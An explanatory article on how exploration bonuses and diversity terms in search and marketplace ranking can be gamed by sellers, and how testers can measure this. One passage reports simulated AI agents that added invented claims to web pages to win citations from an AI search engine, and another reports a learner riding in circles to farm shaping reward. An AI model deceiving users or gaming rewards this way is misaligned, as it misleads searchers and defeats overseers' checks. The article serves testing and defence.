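# Gaming exploration and balance rewards in search systems, and how to test for it

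## How search systems reward exploration and balance

A search system picks a few items from a large stock of documents, products or videos and ranks them for the user, mostly by relevance, an estimate of how well each item meets the request. Many systems add two other rewards. An exploration bonus gives extra score or exposure to items that are new or that the system has little data on. A balance term rewards variety among the results, or an even spread of exposure among items, topics or groups. Both rewards are meant at least partly to help searchers, but authors and sellers can sometimes gain them without offering searchers anything better.

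### A listing with no clicks

Suppose a potter lists a new mug on a marketplace where two hundred mugs already compete for the same search. The ranker orders them by how often past shoppers clicked on each one. The new mug has no clicks, so it lands on the last page, where nobody sees it. Even if it were the best mug on the site, the click data would never show it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, call this a closed feedback loop, in which users respond only to what the system shows them and the system then trains on those responses.

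*AliBoost* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 41.1% of new items at the Chinese retail group Alibaba still drew fewer than 10 displays a day thirty days after launch, even though the platform already ran models meant to help new items. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the image-search and discovery service Pinterest, traces part of the problem to the ranking model itself. It explains that a model that relies on past engagement underestimates fresh items and overestimates old ones, and that the low estimates then reduce the data the model could use to correct itself.

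A search system can solve this problem by giving the mug trial exposure, which means showing it to some shoppers before its record justifies it. In a podcast for its sellers, the craft marketplace Etsy (2018) described a "small, temporary boost" for newly created or renewed listings, which lets Etsy observe how shoppers react and give each listing a quality score.

### The three-part score

In its general form, the score that decides an item's place looks like this:

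score = relevance + exploration bonus + balance term

Relevance depends on the item and the query. The exploration bonus depends on how much data the system has about the item, so it should shrink as the item is shown more often, whether or not the item turns out to be good. The balance term depends on the other items in the results. Suppose a search for "blue mug" returns ten photographs of the same factory mug from ten shops. Each is a good result on its own, but a shopper who has passed over the first gets nothing from the other nine. A balance term would move some of them down to make room for a different mug or a less visible seller.

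Pinterest's system comes close to this sum. Its last stage combines predicted clicks and saves with wider factors such as diversity, and one version adds the exploration bonus there as a separate term. Other platforms reserve slots or a budget of displays for new items. With each of these methods, a participant (anyone whose items the system ranks and who gains when it selects them) receives exposure that relevance alone would not have brought.

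Platforms favor new items for different reasons. Etsy said in 2018 that it did so to collect data on them. According to a 2024 help page, Etsy gave new listings a neutral quality score but also counted how recently a seller had listed or relisted an item, to keep results fresh for frequent shoppers. The lodging site Airbnb presents its treatment of new listings as help for hosts who are getting started. Shen and colleagues worry that producers will stop uploading if nobody sees their new items. A tester should find out the purpose of a bonus, because one meant for learning has a natural end once the data are collected, unlike one that rewards recency.

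### Three rules for choosing what to try

The theory behind exploration bonuses comes from a problem about slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and must decide on each play whether to stay with the one that has paid best so far or try another. Each machine is called an arm. In search, an arm is a document or listing, and playing it means displaying it. The gambler's regret is the value he loses by not always playing the best arm. If the best mug sells to 5 shoppers in 100 and the system shows one that sells to 3 in 100, each display loses 0.02 sales on average, and a thousand such displays lose about 20.

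The crudest rule is random exploration, or epsilon-greedy. The system shows a random item with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise shows the item with the best average so far. If epsilon stays at 0.1, one display in ten always goes to a random item, even after the best one is clear, so regret grows in proportion to time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that regret grows only with the logarithm of time if epsilon falls at the right rate. In their simulations of 100,000 plays, a well-tuned version beat its rivals in almost every case, but its performance dropped quickly when it was badly tuned. It also did worse when there were many poor options, because it tried them all equally often.

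*Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (2024) describes a gentler form. The system fills the first few positions strictly by relevance. From a chosen position onwards, it decides at random, with a set probability, whether to explore at each place. When it explores, it draws a new item at random, with better odds for the more relevant ones.

Auer and colleagues also introduced UCB1, whose name stands for upper confidence bound. Each item gets an index, and the system shows the item with the highest:

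index = average result so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of displays, n is the number of times this item has been displayed, and results lie between 0 and 1 (say, 1 for a click). The square root is the exploration bonus, which measures how far the item's true average could plausibly lie above its observed average. At t = 100,000, the bonus is about 1.52 for an item with 10 displays and about 0.15 for an item with 1,000.

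Under UCB1, a mug with no clicks in its first 10 displays has an index of 1.52, which beats the 1.15 of a mug that all of 1,000 shoppers clicked on. Against a more ordinary rival, with 5 clicks per 100 over 1,000 displays and an index of about 0.20, a mug that nobody ever clicks on keeps winning until roughly its 566th display. The rule is designed to do this, because the system can only distinguish a bad item from an unlucky one by displaying it more. The logarithm also makes a neglected item's bonus grow slowly, so UCB1 never drops an item permanently.

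In return, UCB1 guarantees a limit on how often, in expectation, it shows a weaker item. If the item's true average is d below the best, the limit over t displays is 8 ln t / d², plus a small constant. For a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 displays, that is about 9,200. For a gap of 0.02, which is realistic when click rates are themselves a few per cent, it is about 230,000. This exceeds the total number of displays, so the guarantee is useless at that scale.

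Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each item's possible click rates, draws one value at random from each distribution, and shows the item with the highest draw. Draws for a familiar item stay close to its known average, but draws for a new item vary widely, so a new item occasionally gets the highest draw. *Adaptive, Personalized Diversity for Visual Discovery* (2018) describes the resulting top places as a mix of popular products with high expected values and little-seen products that happened to draw a high score.

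How much a system explores a new item depends heavily on the item's prior, the distribution of click rates the system assumes at the start. A common default treats every click rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives a first guess of 50%. If good items on the site get 2%, that guess is far too high, and it falls to 2% only after 48 displays without a click. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that this default over-explores weak items in large marketplaces, and that slow data pipelines make the problem worse because for hours after launch the system has no results to update its guess. The paper proposes setting the prior by choosing how likely a new item should be to beat the current leader. Pinterest first built its prior from the past engagement of the account that supplied the item, so a seller's history can change how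 much the system explores a new item. It later built the prior from a model that also uses image quality and data from outside the site.

### How platforms allot trial exposure

Large deployed systems receive millions of new items a day, so they first decide how much exposure to give each one instead of simply applying a textbook rule to their whole stock. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate stream of traffic at Google in which new items compete only with each other. Equal shares would waste displays on items that would find an audience anyway and on items that never will. So a model predicts, for each item and each amount of traffic, the chance that the main system will later recommend the item on its own. Likely successes get only as much traffic as they seem to need, doubtful cases get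 the maximum, and unpromising items get traffic in proportion to the feedback they receive.

AliBoost promotes new items in stages, each with a larger budget of displays than the last. A model predicts how a sample of users would respond to each new item and ranks the items accordingly. The bottom 70% start at stage one, the next 20% at stage two and the top 10% at stage three. At the end of a stage, the system compares the item's click rate with the average for its category. The item moves up if it beats the average by a set margin, which rises with each stage. Otherwise it leaves the programme. After Alibaba introduced the scheme, the share of new items with fewer than 10 displays a day fell from 41.1% to 24.5%. When Shen and colleagues switched off the exit rule, the click rate of new items dropped by 6.3% and the number of items that became popular by 11.9%.

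Platforms stop exploring an item at different points. In the short-video system that Su and colleagues studied, an item loses its eligibility once it has collected a set number of positive interactions, and then has to compete without that help. Pinterest also removes an item from exploration when even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate falls below a threshold. Its bonus formula is simpler than UCB1's: a constant divided by the square root of one plus a multiple of the item's displays. Because the formula has no logarithm of time, an item's bonus does not grow while it goes unseen. In search, Pinterest also scales the bonus by relevance and sets a minimum relevance, which keeps an unknown but irrelevant picture from ranking first just because it is new.

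It also matters which users are shown a new item during its trial. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) added a filter to a short-video service. The filter withholds a new video from any user whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's estimated average. Trial displays fell by 20%, but the pool of videos fit to recommend grew by 10%.

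*Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) tracked advertisers in an app store that assigns newcomers a high initial quality score. Of those who first bid in the opening week of the data, 80% received at least 100 displays within six months and 20% received more than 1,000. These displays are valuable to an advertiser even if the store learns nothing from them.

### Participants who respond to the rule

Unlike the slot machines in the original problem, a listing has a person behind it who has interests and can read the help page. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) adds this to the theory by letting participants decide which arms to register, including copies, and giving them a share of what their arms earn.

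Two ideas from game theory describe what such people will do. A best response is the action that benefits a participant most, given the rule and what the others do. An equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by changing their own action alone. In an invented example, two potters sell on a site that boosts renewed listings and charges 2 a week for daily renewal. If neither renews, each earns 10 a week. If only one renews, that potter earns 14, or 12 after the fee, and the other earns 6. If both renew, the boosts cancel out and each keeps 8 after the fee. Renewing is the best response whatever the other potter does, since 12 beats 10 and 8 beats 6. In equilibrium, both therefore renew every day and are worse off than if neither had, while shoppers see the same listings they would have seen anyway.

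In 2018, Etsy's staff told sellers that daily renewal was not an effective strategy and that their time would be better spent giving shoppers what they need to decide. In terms of the example, they were claiming that the extra earnings are smaller than the cost. A tester would want figures to support this claim, but Etsy gave none.

The advice also distinguishes between improvement, gaming and attack. A seller improves a listing when the change serves shoppers better, for instance through a clearer photograph or an accurate size. Gaming means raising one's own reward under the rule without supplying the value the rule was meant to reward, as when a seller renews an unchanged listing to get a second trial. An attacker wants the results to be bad, perhaps to drive users away, and may accept a loss to make them so. Making manipulation unprofitable will therefore stop a gamer but may not stop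 an attacker. Someone who sabotages a rival's trial to take the rival's place is still gaming, because they do it to gain exposure for themselves.

The same edit can be an improvement or gaming, depending on whether users gain, so no list of permitted edits can separate the two. In the same podcast, an Etsy editor looked at a bangle keychain that buyers could have personalised with an initial, and suggested tags such as "monogram keychain". That tag would help shoppers who wanted a monogram find one, but on a plain keychain it would attract the same shoppers and disappoint them. To tell the two cases apart, the tester has to find out whether the people who clicked went on to buy the keychain and keep it, because clicks may rise in both cases.

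## Stating who could game the system and what would count as success

A tester cannot try every trick, so testing begins with a threat model, a short document that lists who could gain from manipulating the system, what they can do and what they want. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a search system, it makes sense to include the attacker's budget too, since most people who game a ranking do it for money and stop when it is no longer profitable.

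### The participants

A single author with one document has the least power to game the system. The author controls the wording and the time of posting, has perhaps a few evenings to work on it, and wants to rank higher for one or two queries. The author rarely knows the ranking rule but can see where the document ends up. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, used data from competitions that put students in this position. The students edited texts of at most 150 words to rank higher under an undisclosed ranking function. They saw the new ranking after each round, and good results earned them a bonus on their course grade.

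A seller with many listings also controls how many items to post. The seller can give each one a different title and compare their ranks, and so will learn the rule faster than the single author. The seller's budget is listing fees and staff time. The aim is the shop's total sales, so the seller can sacrifice some listings as experiments.

One person with many accounts can do all of this while looking like several independent sellers, which defeats any limit per seller. The attacker's budget then depends on the price of a fake account. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track what online services charge for the text-message code that verifies one. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) reports their average prices as $0.08 for the shop platform Shopify and $0.12 for Amazon. Prices are much higher in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show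 photo identification. Fake sellers will also cost more to create on a marketplace that asks for a bank account as well as a phone number.

Someone who can produce clicks controls feedback, and may sell those clicks to sellers. Sellers can also buy feedback by more accepted means, such as coupons that lead to better ratings. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) models sellers who each have a fixed budget for altering the feedback on their own item and want the system to show it as often as possible.

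The threat model needs a separate entry for a rival who wants another item demoted, because such a rival can do far more harm with the same budget. For UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, Feng and colleagues proved that users' total loss grows at most in proportion to the sellers' combined budget, once that budget exceeds the loss that ordinary learning causes. But the proof assumes that nobody can spoil the feedback on the best item. Feng and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on UCB and epsilon-greedy, in which an attacker who can alter any item's feedback makes users lose value at a constant rate, using a budget that grows only with the logarithm of the number of displays. If the threat model omits the rival, a system that is easy to wreck could therefore pass the test.

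An automated agent controls the same text as a human author but can produce hundreds of versions in an afternoon, with its owner paying only for computing. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) simulated agents that rewrite web pages to get them cited in an AI search engine's answers. Over five rounds on shopping queries, the agents went from making mild edits to adding unsupported claims and invented details, even though the engine's instructions included a warning about manipulation. An agent tries to raise whatever score its owner chose, so the owner may not know what it has written.

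### Who can change each quantity

The tester next asks who can change each quantity that the score rewards, and how much it would cost them. For example, a hypothetical craft marketplace charges $0.20 to post a listing and takes a $2 commission on a $20 mug. Its score favors new and little-shown listings, results that look different from those around them, and shops with an "independent maker" label. All the prices below are assumptions.

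| Quantity | Who can change it | Cheapest change that gives shoppers nothing | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | The seller | Relist the same mug | $0.20 |
| Number of displays | The seller | Post the mug again, so that its count starts at zero | $0.20 |
| | A rival | Run searches that display the mug and never click | Almost nothing |
| Distance from other results | The seller | Photograph the mug against an odd background | A few minutes |
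| | A rival | Post look-alikes next to it | $0.20 each |
| Group label | The seller | Tick the "independent maker" box | Free |
| | A person with many accounts | Open another shop | $0.10 for a phone code |
| Click rate | The seller | Pay for clicks on the mug | $0.05 per click |
| | A rival | Run searches that display the mug and never click | Almost nothing |
| Purchases kept for 30 days | A seller with several accounts | Buy the mug from oneself | $2 plus postage |

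A rival can inflate the mug's display count by running searches, even though the count comes from the marketplace's own logs. The same searches use up the mug's exploration bonus and lower its click rate. The seller also has only partial control over distance, because it depends on what other people post. The marketplace can make some of these signals harder to manipulate, for example by counting only displays to logged-in shoppers. Purchases that buyers keep are the hardest to fake, but they are rare and take weeks to confirm, so a system that has to judge new items quickly can't rely on them alone.

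The same question applies to any evidence that the platform uses to check a claim. Xu and colleagues propose a defence that gives a rewritten page credit for facts that its earlier version supports. In one test, they also let the attacker create an outside "support page" that backed up its invented claims. When the system checked claims against that page, it missed a substantial share of the unsupported ones. The earlier version is safer evidence because the attacker cannot alter it afterwards. However, a seller who plans ahead could put false claims in the earlier version, and Xu and colleagues concede that these may still earn credit.

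### Measuring the gain and the harm

A manipulation succeeds for the participant if it pays, which the tester measures as follows:

gain from gaming = payoff from the best manipulation found − honest payoff − cost of the manipulation

For the potter who renewed daily while the other did not, this comes to 14 − 10 − 2 = 2 a week. The cost should cover more than fees. In the model of Xu and colleagues, it includes the editing, the drift away from the facts and the risk of detection. Because the calculation uses the best manipulation found, a tester who searches lazily will report a small gain. The figure is therefore a lower limit on what a determined participant could earn, and the tester should report how thorough the search was.

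The harm to users is the extra regret that the manipulation causes. A system that explores has some regret anyway, so the tester subtracts the regret without the manipulation from the regret with it. Each item's true quality has to be measured from a source that the manipulator has not influenced. Otherwise a mug with bought clicks will look like a good mug, and the tester will miss the harm.

The two measurements can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a manipulation costs $800 a month and moves 35,000 displays from the best mug on the site to the manipulator's mug. The best mug sells to 5 shoppers in 100, and a seller earns $5 per sale.

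If the manipulator's mug is nearly as good as the best one and sells to 4.9 shoppers in 100, the extra displays bring 1,715 sales worth $8,575, and the manipulator gains $7,775. This hardly harms shoppers, because the same displays would have led to 1,750 purchases of the best mug, so only 35 purchases are lost.

If the manipulator's mug is poor and only 0.5 in 100 shoppers buy it, the same displays bring 175 sales worth $875. The manipulator gains $75, but the harm rises to 1,575 lost purchases, 45 times as many as before.

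The gain depends on how well the manipulator's own item sells, and the harm depends on how much better the displaced item was, so a tester needs to report both. Judged by harm alone, the first case would pass, even though a profit of $7,775 gives every seller on the site a reason to do the same. A tester who looked only at the gain might dismiss the second case because the profit is just $75, but a slightly cheaper method would double that profit, and a rival who wants the best mug gone would accept a loss. In both cases the honest potter loses 1,750 sales, which neither figure includes, so a marketplace that worries about sellers leaving should record those lost sales separately.

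For a search engine that writes answers, lost answer quality takes the place of regret, and a tester has to measure it directly. Xu and colleagues tested an engine that searched several times before answering. A defence based on warnings and reordering cut the visibility of the manipulated pages by 28% compared with no defence, but the answers did not measurably improve. Their average score, as graded by a language model, went from 0.584 to 0.578. The comparison has no run without an attack, so it does not show how much harm the manipulation did.

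### Separating gaming from improvement

The gain formula only makes sense if the tester can tell a manipulation from an honest improvement. Researchers in strategic classification, who study how people change their behavior in response to a rule that judges them, have worked on this problem for a decade. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils by the number of books at home, parents could improve their children's chances by buying books and leaving them unread in the attic.

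In this model, the designer publishes a rule and each person then decides whether to change their details. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person gains by changing them if that secures acceptance and costs less than 2. Suppose that each book costs 0.04 in these units and that a school wants families who own more than 100. A family can profitably buy up to 49 books, so if the school sets the bar at 150, only families who started with more than 100 will reach it. The rule then selects the families the school wants, but a family with 120 books has to buy 30 useless ones to be accepted.

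Hardt and colleagues assume that buying books never changes the child, so every change in their model is gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, drop that assumption. They compare people's average true quality before and after they respond to the rule. If quality rises, the rule produces improvement, and if only the score rises, the rule produces gaming. Their example is a company that favors programmers who contribute to open-source projects. The rule improves applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but it only increases their contributions if good programmers simply tend to contribute more. The company's past data could look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that produce improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what.

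If longer descriptions in a marketplace correlate with satisfied buyers, the tester still needs an experiment to justify rewarding length. The tester could, for example, lengthen the descriptions of a random half of listings and see whether buyers keep more of what they order.

Miller and colleagues show that a designer can't rely on rewarding only what causes quality, because the outcome also depends on costs. Kept purchases do not make a mug good, but rewarding them will still produce better mugs if improving the mug costs less than faking the purchases. The table therefore needs a column of prices. In the model of *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), which changes count as manipulation also depends on the rule in force, so a tester should revisit the table whenever the score changes.

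### Full knowledge or black-box probing

Hardt and colleagues also assume that everyone knows the rule exactly. A tester can make the same assumption and search the scoring code for the most profitable manipulation. This worst-case test suits the design stage, when the rule is still easy to change. Xu and colleagues ran such a test on their own defence by telling the simulated supplier how the credit worked and letting it optimize against the rule over several rounds. The defence did worse than against an uninformed supplier, but still much better than the one based on warnings. This is encouraging, though one automated supplier's failure to break a rule does not prove that nobody can. But assuming full knowledge may lead a designer to give up a useful bonus because of an attack that no real seller would discover.

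In black-box probing, the tester sees only what a seller sees, usually the resulting ranks. This is closer to practice, but the result depends heavily on the tester's tools. Nachimovsky and colleagues had several automated agents promote documents, and measured each agent's average climb in rank as a share of the largest climb possible. When the ranker was the language model Llama, an agent also built on Llama scored 0.640, while one built on Gemma, another language model, scored 0.280. An agent that matched keywords scored only 0.049, so a tester with no other agent would have judged the ranker almost immune to gaming.

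Some platforms hope that secrecy will close the gap between the two kinds of test in their favor. Hardt and colleagues doubted it, since rules leak and outsiders can infer them from results. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) found that secrecy can make decisions less accurate. They consider a bank that expects applicants to adjust their details to look better, so it raises its cutoff to compensate. If the cutoff is secret, applicants guess it from their friends' results. Those who guess slightly too low fall just short, and the bank rejects them, including people who would have repaid. A small error in the guess can affect a large group, because many people aim for the same cutoff. Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting rise in the bank's error rate the price of opacity. It was sometimes large in their experiments, which included real loan data,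 but they also found cases where secrecy reduced errors.

A search ranking has no fixed threshold, so these results apply only loosely. A tester can still measure how much secrecy protects a particular site by comparing the gains from both tests. If full knowledge yields $7,775 a month and black-box probing yields only $500, the difference is roughly the protection the platform would lose if the rule leaked.

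## Checking whether the exploration bonus can be collected without end

An exploration bonus should run out as the system learns about an item, but a seller may be able to make the system discard what it has learned by deleting a mug's listing and posting it again. An author may also publish a page whose contents change at random, so that the system can never finish learning about it. In both cases the bonus can be collected repeatedly, and even a small bonus is worth pursuing if it can be collected every week.

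### Bonuses that cancel

Forgetting has a close parallel in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the program learns slowly because it has to reach the goal by chance before it gets any feedback. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), that the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal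 and lost nothing on the rest.

Klassen's lecture slides include a smaller version with numbers. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so a round trip gives 1. The learner can repeat the trip forever, eventually collecting more reward than it would get from reaching the goal.

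Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives each state, meaning each situation the learner can be in, a number called its potential and written Φ. The bonus for a move is then

bonus = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with one now. Take γ = 1 and three states, A, B and C, with potentials 2, 5 and 9. A learner that goes round the loop once receives:

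- from A to B: 5 − 2 = 3
- from B to C: 9 − 5 = 4
- from C back to A: 2 − 9 = −7

The total is 0. A rule that rewarded gains in potential and ignored losses, like the bicycle rule, would give a bonus of 7 on every lap. In Klassen's example, if the potential rises by 3 with each step forward, each step back carries an extra penalty of 3. A round trip then has a net penalty of 2, the same as without the bonus.

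The cancellation works on any path, because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates the result that the bonuses over T steps add up to γ^T·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If γ is below 1 and the path never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, so every path from the same start collects the same total. The bonus therefore can't change which behavior is best.

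With γ below 1, however, the bonuses around a loop may not add up to zero. If γ is 0.9, a state with a potential of −10 gives a learner a bonus of 1 for each step it stays there. The learner gains nothing by staying, because every other endless route from that state has the same discounted total of 10, but a tester who added up the bonuses without discounting would wrongly report a loophole. A marketplace can avoid this problem by treating γ as 1 for cycles of a few days.

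Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of added reward may lead the learner to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a bonus may still be harmless, but someone has to check.

### The loop test

For a search system, the check is whether a participant can return to its starting point with a net bonus. The participant is back at its starting point when shoppers see the same mug at the same price with the same photographs, even if the system's record of the mug has changed. That record includes the mug's age, display count, clicks and stage in any trial programme.

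The tester first lists everything a seller can do that alters this record, which will usually include editing, renewing, ending and relisting, changing the category, and setting the stock to zero and back. The tester then takes a listing with a long history on a test copy of the site and tries sequences of these actions that leave the mug as shoppers first saw it. If the bonus is higher afterwards than before, the rule contains a loop. Under UCB1, for example, the bonus depends on the display count, so any sequence that resets the count to zero restores the bonus in full. The tester should repeat each sequence several times, since a system might allow a second trial but not a third. These tests cover one listing at a time, and posting several copies at once needs a separate test.

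A loop is worth a seller's effort only if it makes money. Suppose a reset brings 500 extra displays, 0.5% of them lead to a sale, and each sale earns $8. All the figures in the table are assumptions.

| | Renewal that keeps the listing's history | Deletion and a new listing |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Profit on them | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Fee | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Later sales lost with the history | $0 | $48.00 |
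| Net gain per reset | $19.80 | −$28.20 |

The bonus is the same in both cases, but the seller profits only from the renewal. The deletion is unprofitable because the seller gives up valuable history, and that loss protects the system.

This protection is weakest for unpopular items, where the system needs it most. A mug that shoppers have ignored for a year has no good record to lose, and a reset may erase a bad one. Even if the mug sells to only 1 shopper in 2,000, the 500 displays from a reset bring an average of a quarter of a sale, or $2, which is ten times the fee. If those displays would otherwise have gone to a mug that sells to 2 shoppers in 100, each reset leads to nearly ten fewer purchases. The system may therefore repeatedly give trial exposure to items that it has already found to sell poorly.

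### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem concerns a learner's own reward, but sellers receive displays rather than points in a ranking score, and displays are not proportional to the score. Suppose a bonus of 0.3 lifts a mug from the fifth page to the first for a week and brings it 500 displays. Later the system applies a penalty of 0.3 to cancel the bonus, and the mug drops from the fifth page to the eighth, where it loses perhaps 5 displays. The seller is still about 495 displays ahead, although the score changes sum to zero. The tester therefore has to add up displays, or better still money, around the loop.

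Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that the earlier proofs assume a state's potential never changes. An exploration bonus shrinks as displays accumulate, so the display count has to be part of the state for those proofs to apply. UCB1's formula also contains the total number of displays on the site, which would have to be part of the state too.

Other sellers may be learning in the same environment. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the theorem to this case. If the others hold their behavior fixed, a potential-based bonus shifts one learner's total by the potential of the starting state, whatever that learner does, so its best responses and the game's equilibria stay the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*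 (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) also proves the converse, that a bonus of any other form may change the equilibria of some game.

But a game can have several equilibria, and a bonus can influence which one the players reach. In an experiment by Devlin and Kudenko, the first of two learners chose between a safe route with a reward of 9 and a risky route. On the risky route, both learners then picked an action, and the reward was 10 if their actions matched and −10 if they didn't. Without a bonus, the pairs settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. A bonus based on a well-chosen potential raised this to 100%. One based on a potential that favored mismatches lowered it to 0%, and the learners chose the safe route, which was also an equilibrium of the original game. When the experimenters added rewards that did not come from a potential, including 30 for reaching the mismatch, the learners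 settled on mismatching, which was not an equilibrium of the original game.

So even a bonus that passes the loop test can push sellers from one stable habit into a worse one. The test rules out only one kind of damage, and testers have to look for the rest by running competitions between simulated or real sellers.

Changing the game is not always a mistake, either. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they cooperated. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that if each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. A platform that gives newcomers extra exposure so that producers keep uploading is also trying to change behavior, so it makes little sense to require that its bonus leave behavior unchanged. The loop test still applies, because the platform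 wants new mugs, not the same mug uploaded every week.

### Relisting on Etsy, eBay and Airbnb

Relisting is the obvious loop to try on a real marketplace. Public evidence shows that sellers believe it works and that at least two platforms take recency into account, but there is little evidence of how much a listing gains from a reset.

Etsy confirmed on a 2024 help page that relisting counts. It also said there that a new listing's neutral quality score does not affect its placement. If that is true, any advantage from renewing had to come from recency.

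eRank's *For Etsy SEO*, an article by a seller coach on the site of a company that offers search tools to Etsy sellers, describes how people used this. In Etsy's early days, some sellers selected every listing in their shop and renewed them all daily, at 20 cents each. A shop with 100 listings would have paid $20 a day. According to the coach, renewing a listing keeps its quality score and posting the item afresh forfeits it. These are the two columns of the table above. She advises sellers to renew what sells and relist what doesn't, which is also what the arithmetic recommends. She adds that Etsy "caught on" and that daily renewal without engagement now pushes a shop down. She offers no data for this, and her account is weak evidence for anything except what sellers tell each other.

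eBay has argued against the practice in public. Morton (2025), in *The "End & Relist" Myth?*, reports on a seller conference where eBay's senior director of search, Pete Dainty, presented a slide on it. The slide said that frequent ending and relisting wipes out a listing's performance data, watchers and cart additions, and leads to fewer sales in the long run. Dainty gave two mechanisms. Google takes about three days to fetch 90% of eBay's stock, so a listing that ends soon afterwards leaves a dead link. And shoppers who have saved a search recognize the supposedly new item, don't click on it, and so lower its ranking.

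According to the same slide, recency does play a role, though a smaller one than relevance, competitiveness and engagement. At a later session, a seller said that other eBay employees had recommended ending and relisting after 90 days. One of the two product managers replied that eBay had work to do on consistent messaging, that many sellers reported good results, and that they should experiment. Dainty's mechanisms are plausible and describe real drawbacks of a reset, but he gave no figures for the drawbacks or the gain. eBay also has its own reasons to discourage relisting, since it has to store every copy.

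In *Relisting*, an article for an e-commerce trade site, Brackin describes an eBay client with thousands of slow-moving listings. On 15 January, he ended the bottom third, chosen by age and lack of activity, and immediately relisted them. He did this when they were due for monthly renewal, so he paid no extra fee. Over the next two weeks, views averaged 35% to 45% higher than in the previous two weeks.

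Brackin acknowledges that this was not an A/B test. The earlier fortnight fell right after New Year, when shopping may have been slow. He also picked the listings that were doing worst, and some would probably have recovered without help. He did not report sales. The result is consistent with anything from a strong loop to almost none.

Accounts differ on whether Airbnb still gives new listings a bonus. PriceLabs' *The Airbnb New Listing Boost Is Gone* says that Airbnb used to give a 30-day boost and has weakened or eliminated it, but that two to four weeks of slightly wider exposure may remain. PriceLabs sells pricing software, recommends it in the same article, and does not say where its data come from. Its explanation, that poor listings got exposure they could not turn into bookings, is at least sensible. The article also mentions that Airbnb shows no star rating until a listing has three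 reviews, which would deter a host from starting afresh with a new listing.

A platform can measure the gain directly instead of relying on stories like these. It can take a few thousand old listings, reset only the recency of a random half, and compare displays and sales over the following month. The two halves should come from different searches. Otherwise the reset listings would take displays from the untouched ones, and the comparison would exaggerate the gain. The result would replace the invented figure of 500 displays in the table.

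### Novelty that never wears off

The second failure can happen without a reset. Some learning systems, including some that explore an environment on their own, predict what they will see next and get a bonus equal to the size of their error. This works well when the errors come from ignorance, because the system's predictions improve with practice and the bonus shrinks. But practice doesn't reduce errors that come from chance, so the system can keep collecting the bonus for them.

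The usual example is a television that shows random pictures. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues put one in a simulated maze and gave the learner an action that changed the channel. The learner earned a bonus for surprise, and the pictures stayed surprising. With the television there, the learner took much longer to learn to reach the goal, though it sometimes succeeded given enough time.

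In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) formally distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which is what the learner doesn't know yet but could find out, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no amount of data removes. They warn that a bonus that mixes the two may never diminish, and that a persistent bonus can pull the learner away from the best solution to its actual task.

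Someone who knows that a coin is fair predicts 0.5 for each toss, scoring heads as 1 and tails as 0, and is off by 0.5 every time. A bonus for prediction error is therefore as large on the millionth toss as on the first. Caron and colleagues study an alternative, information gain, which measures how much an observation reduces the learner's uncertainty about the underlying rule. For a learner who starts with no idea how biased the coin is, the first toss gives about 0.28 bits of information on average. After 100 tosses with an even split, the next one gives about 0.007 bits, and after 1,000 about 0.0007. Caron and colleagues proved that bonuses of this kind converge to zero as the learner becomes certain about its environment.

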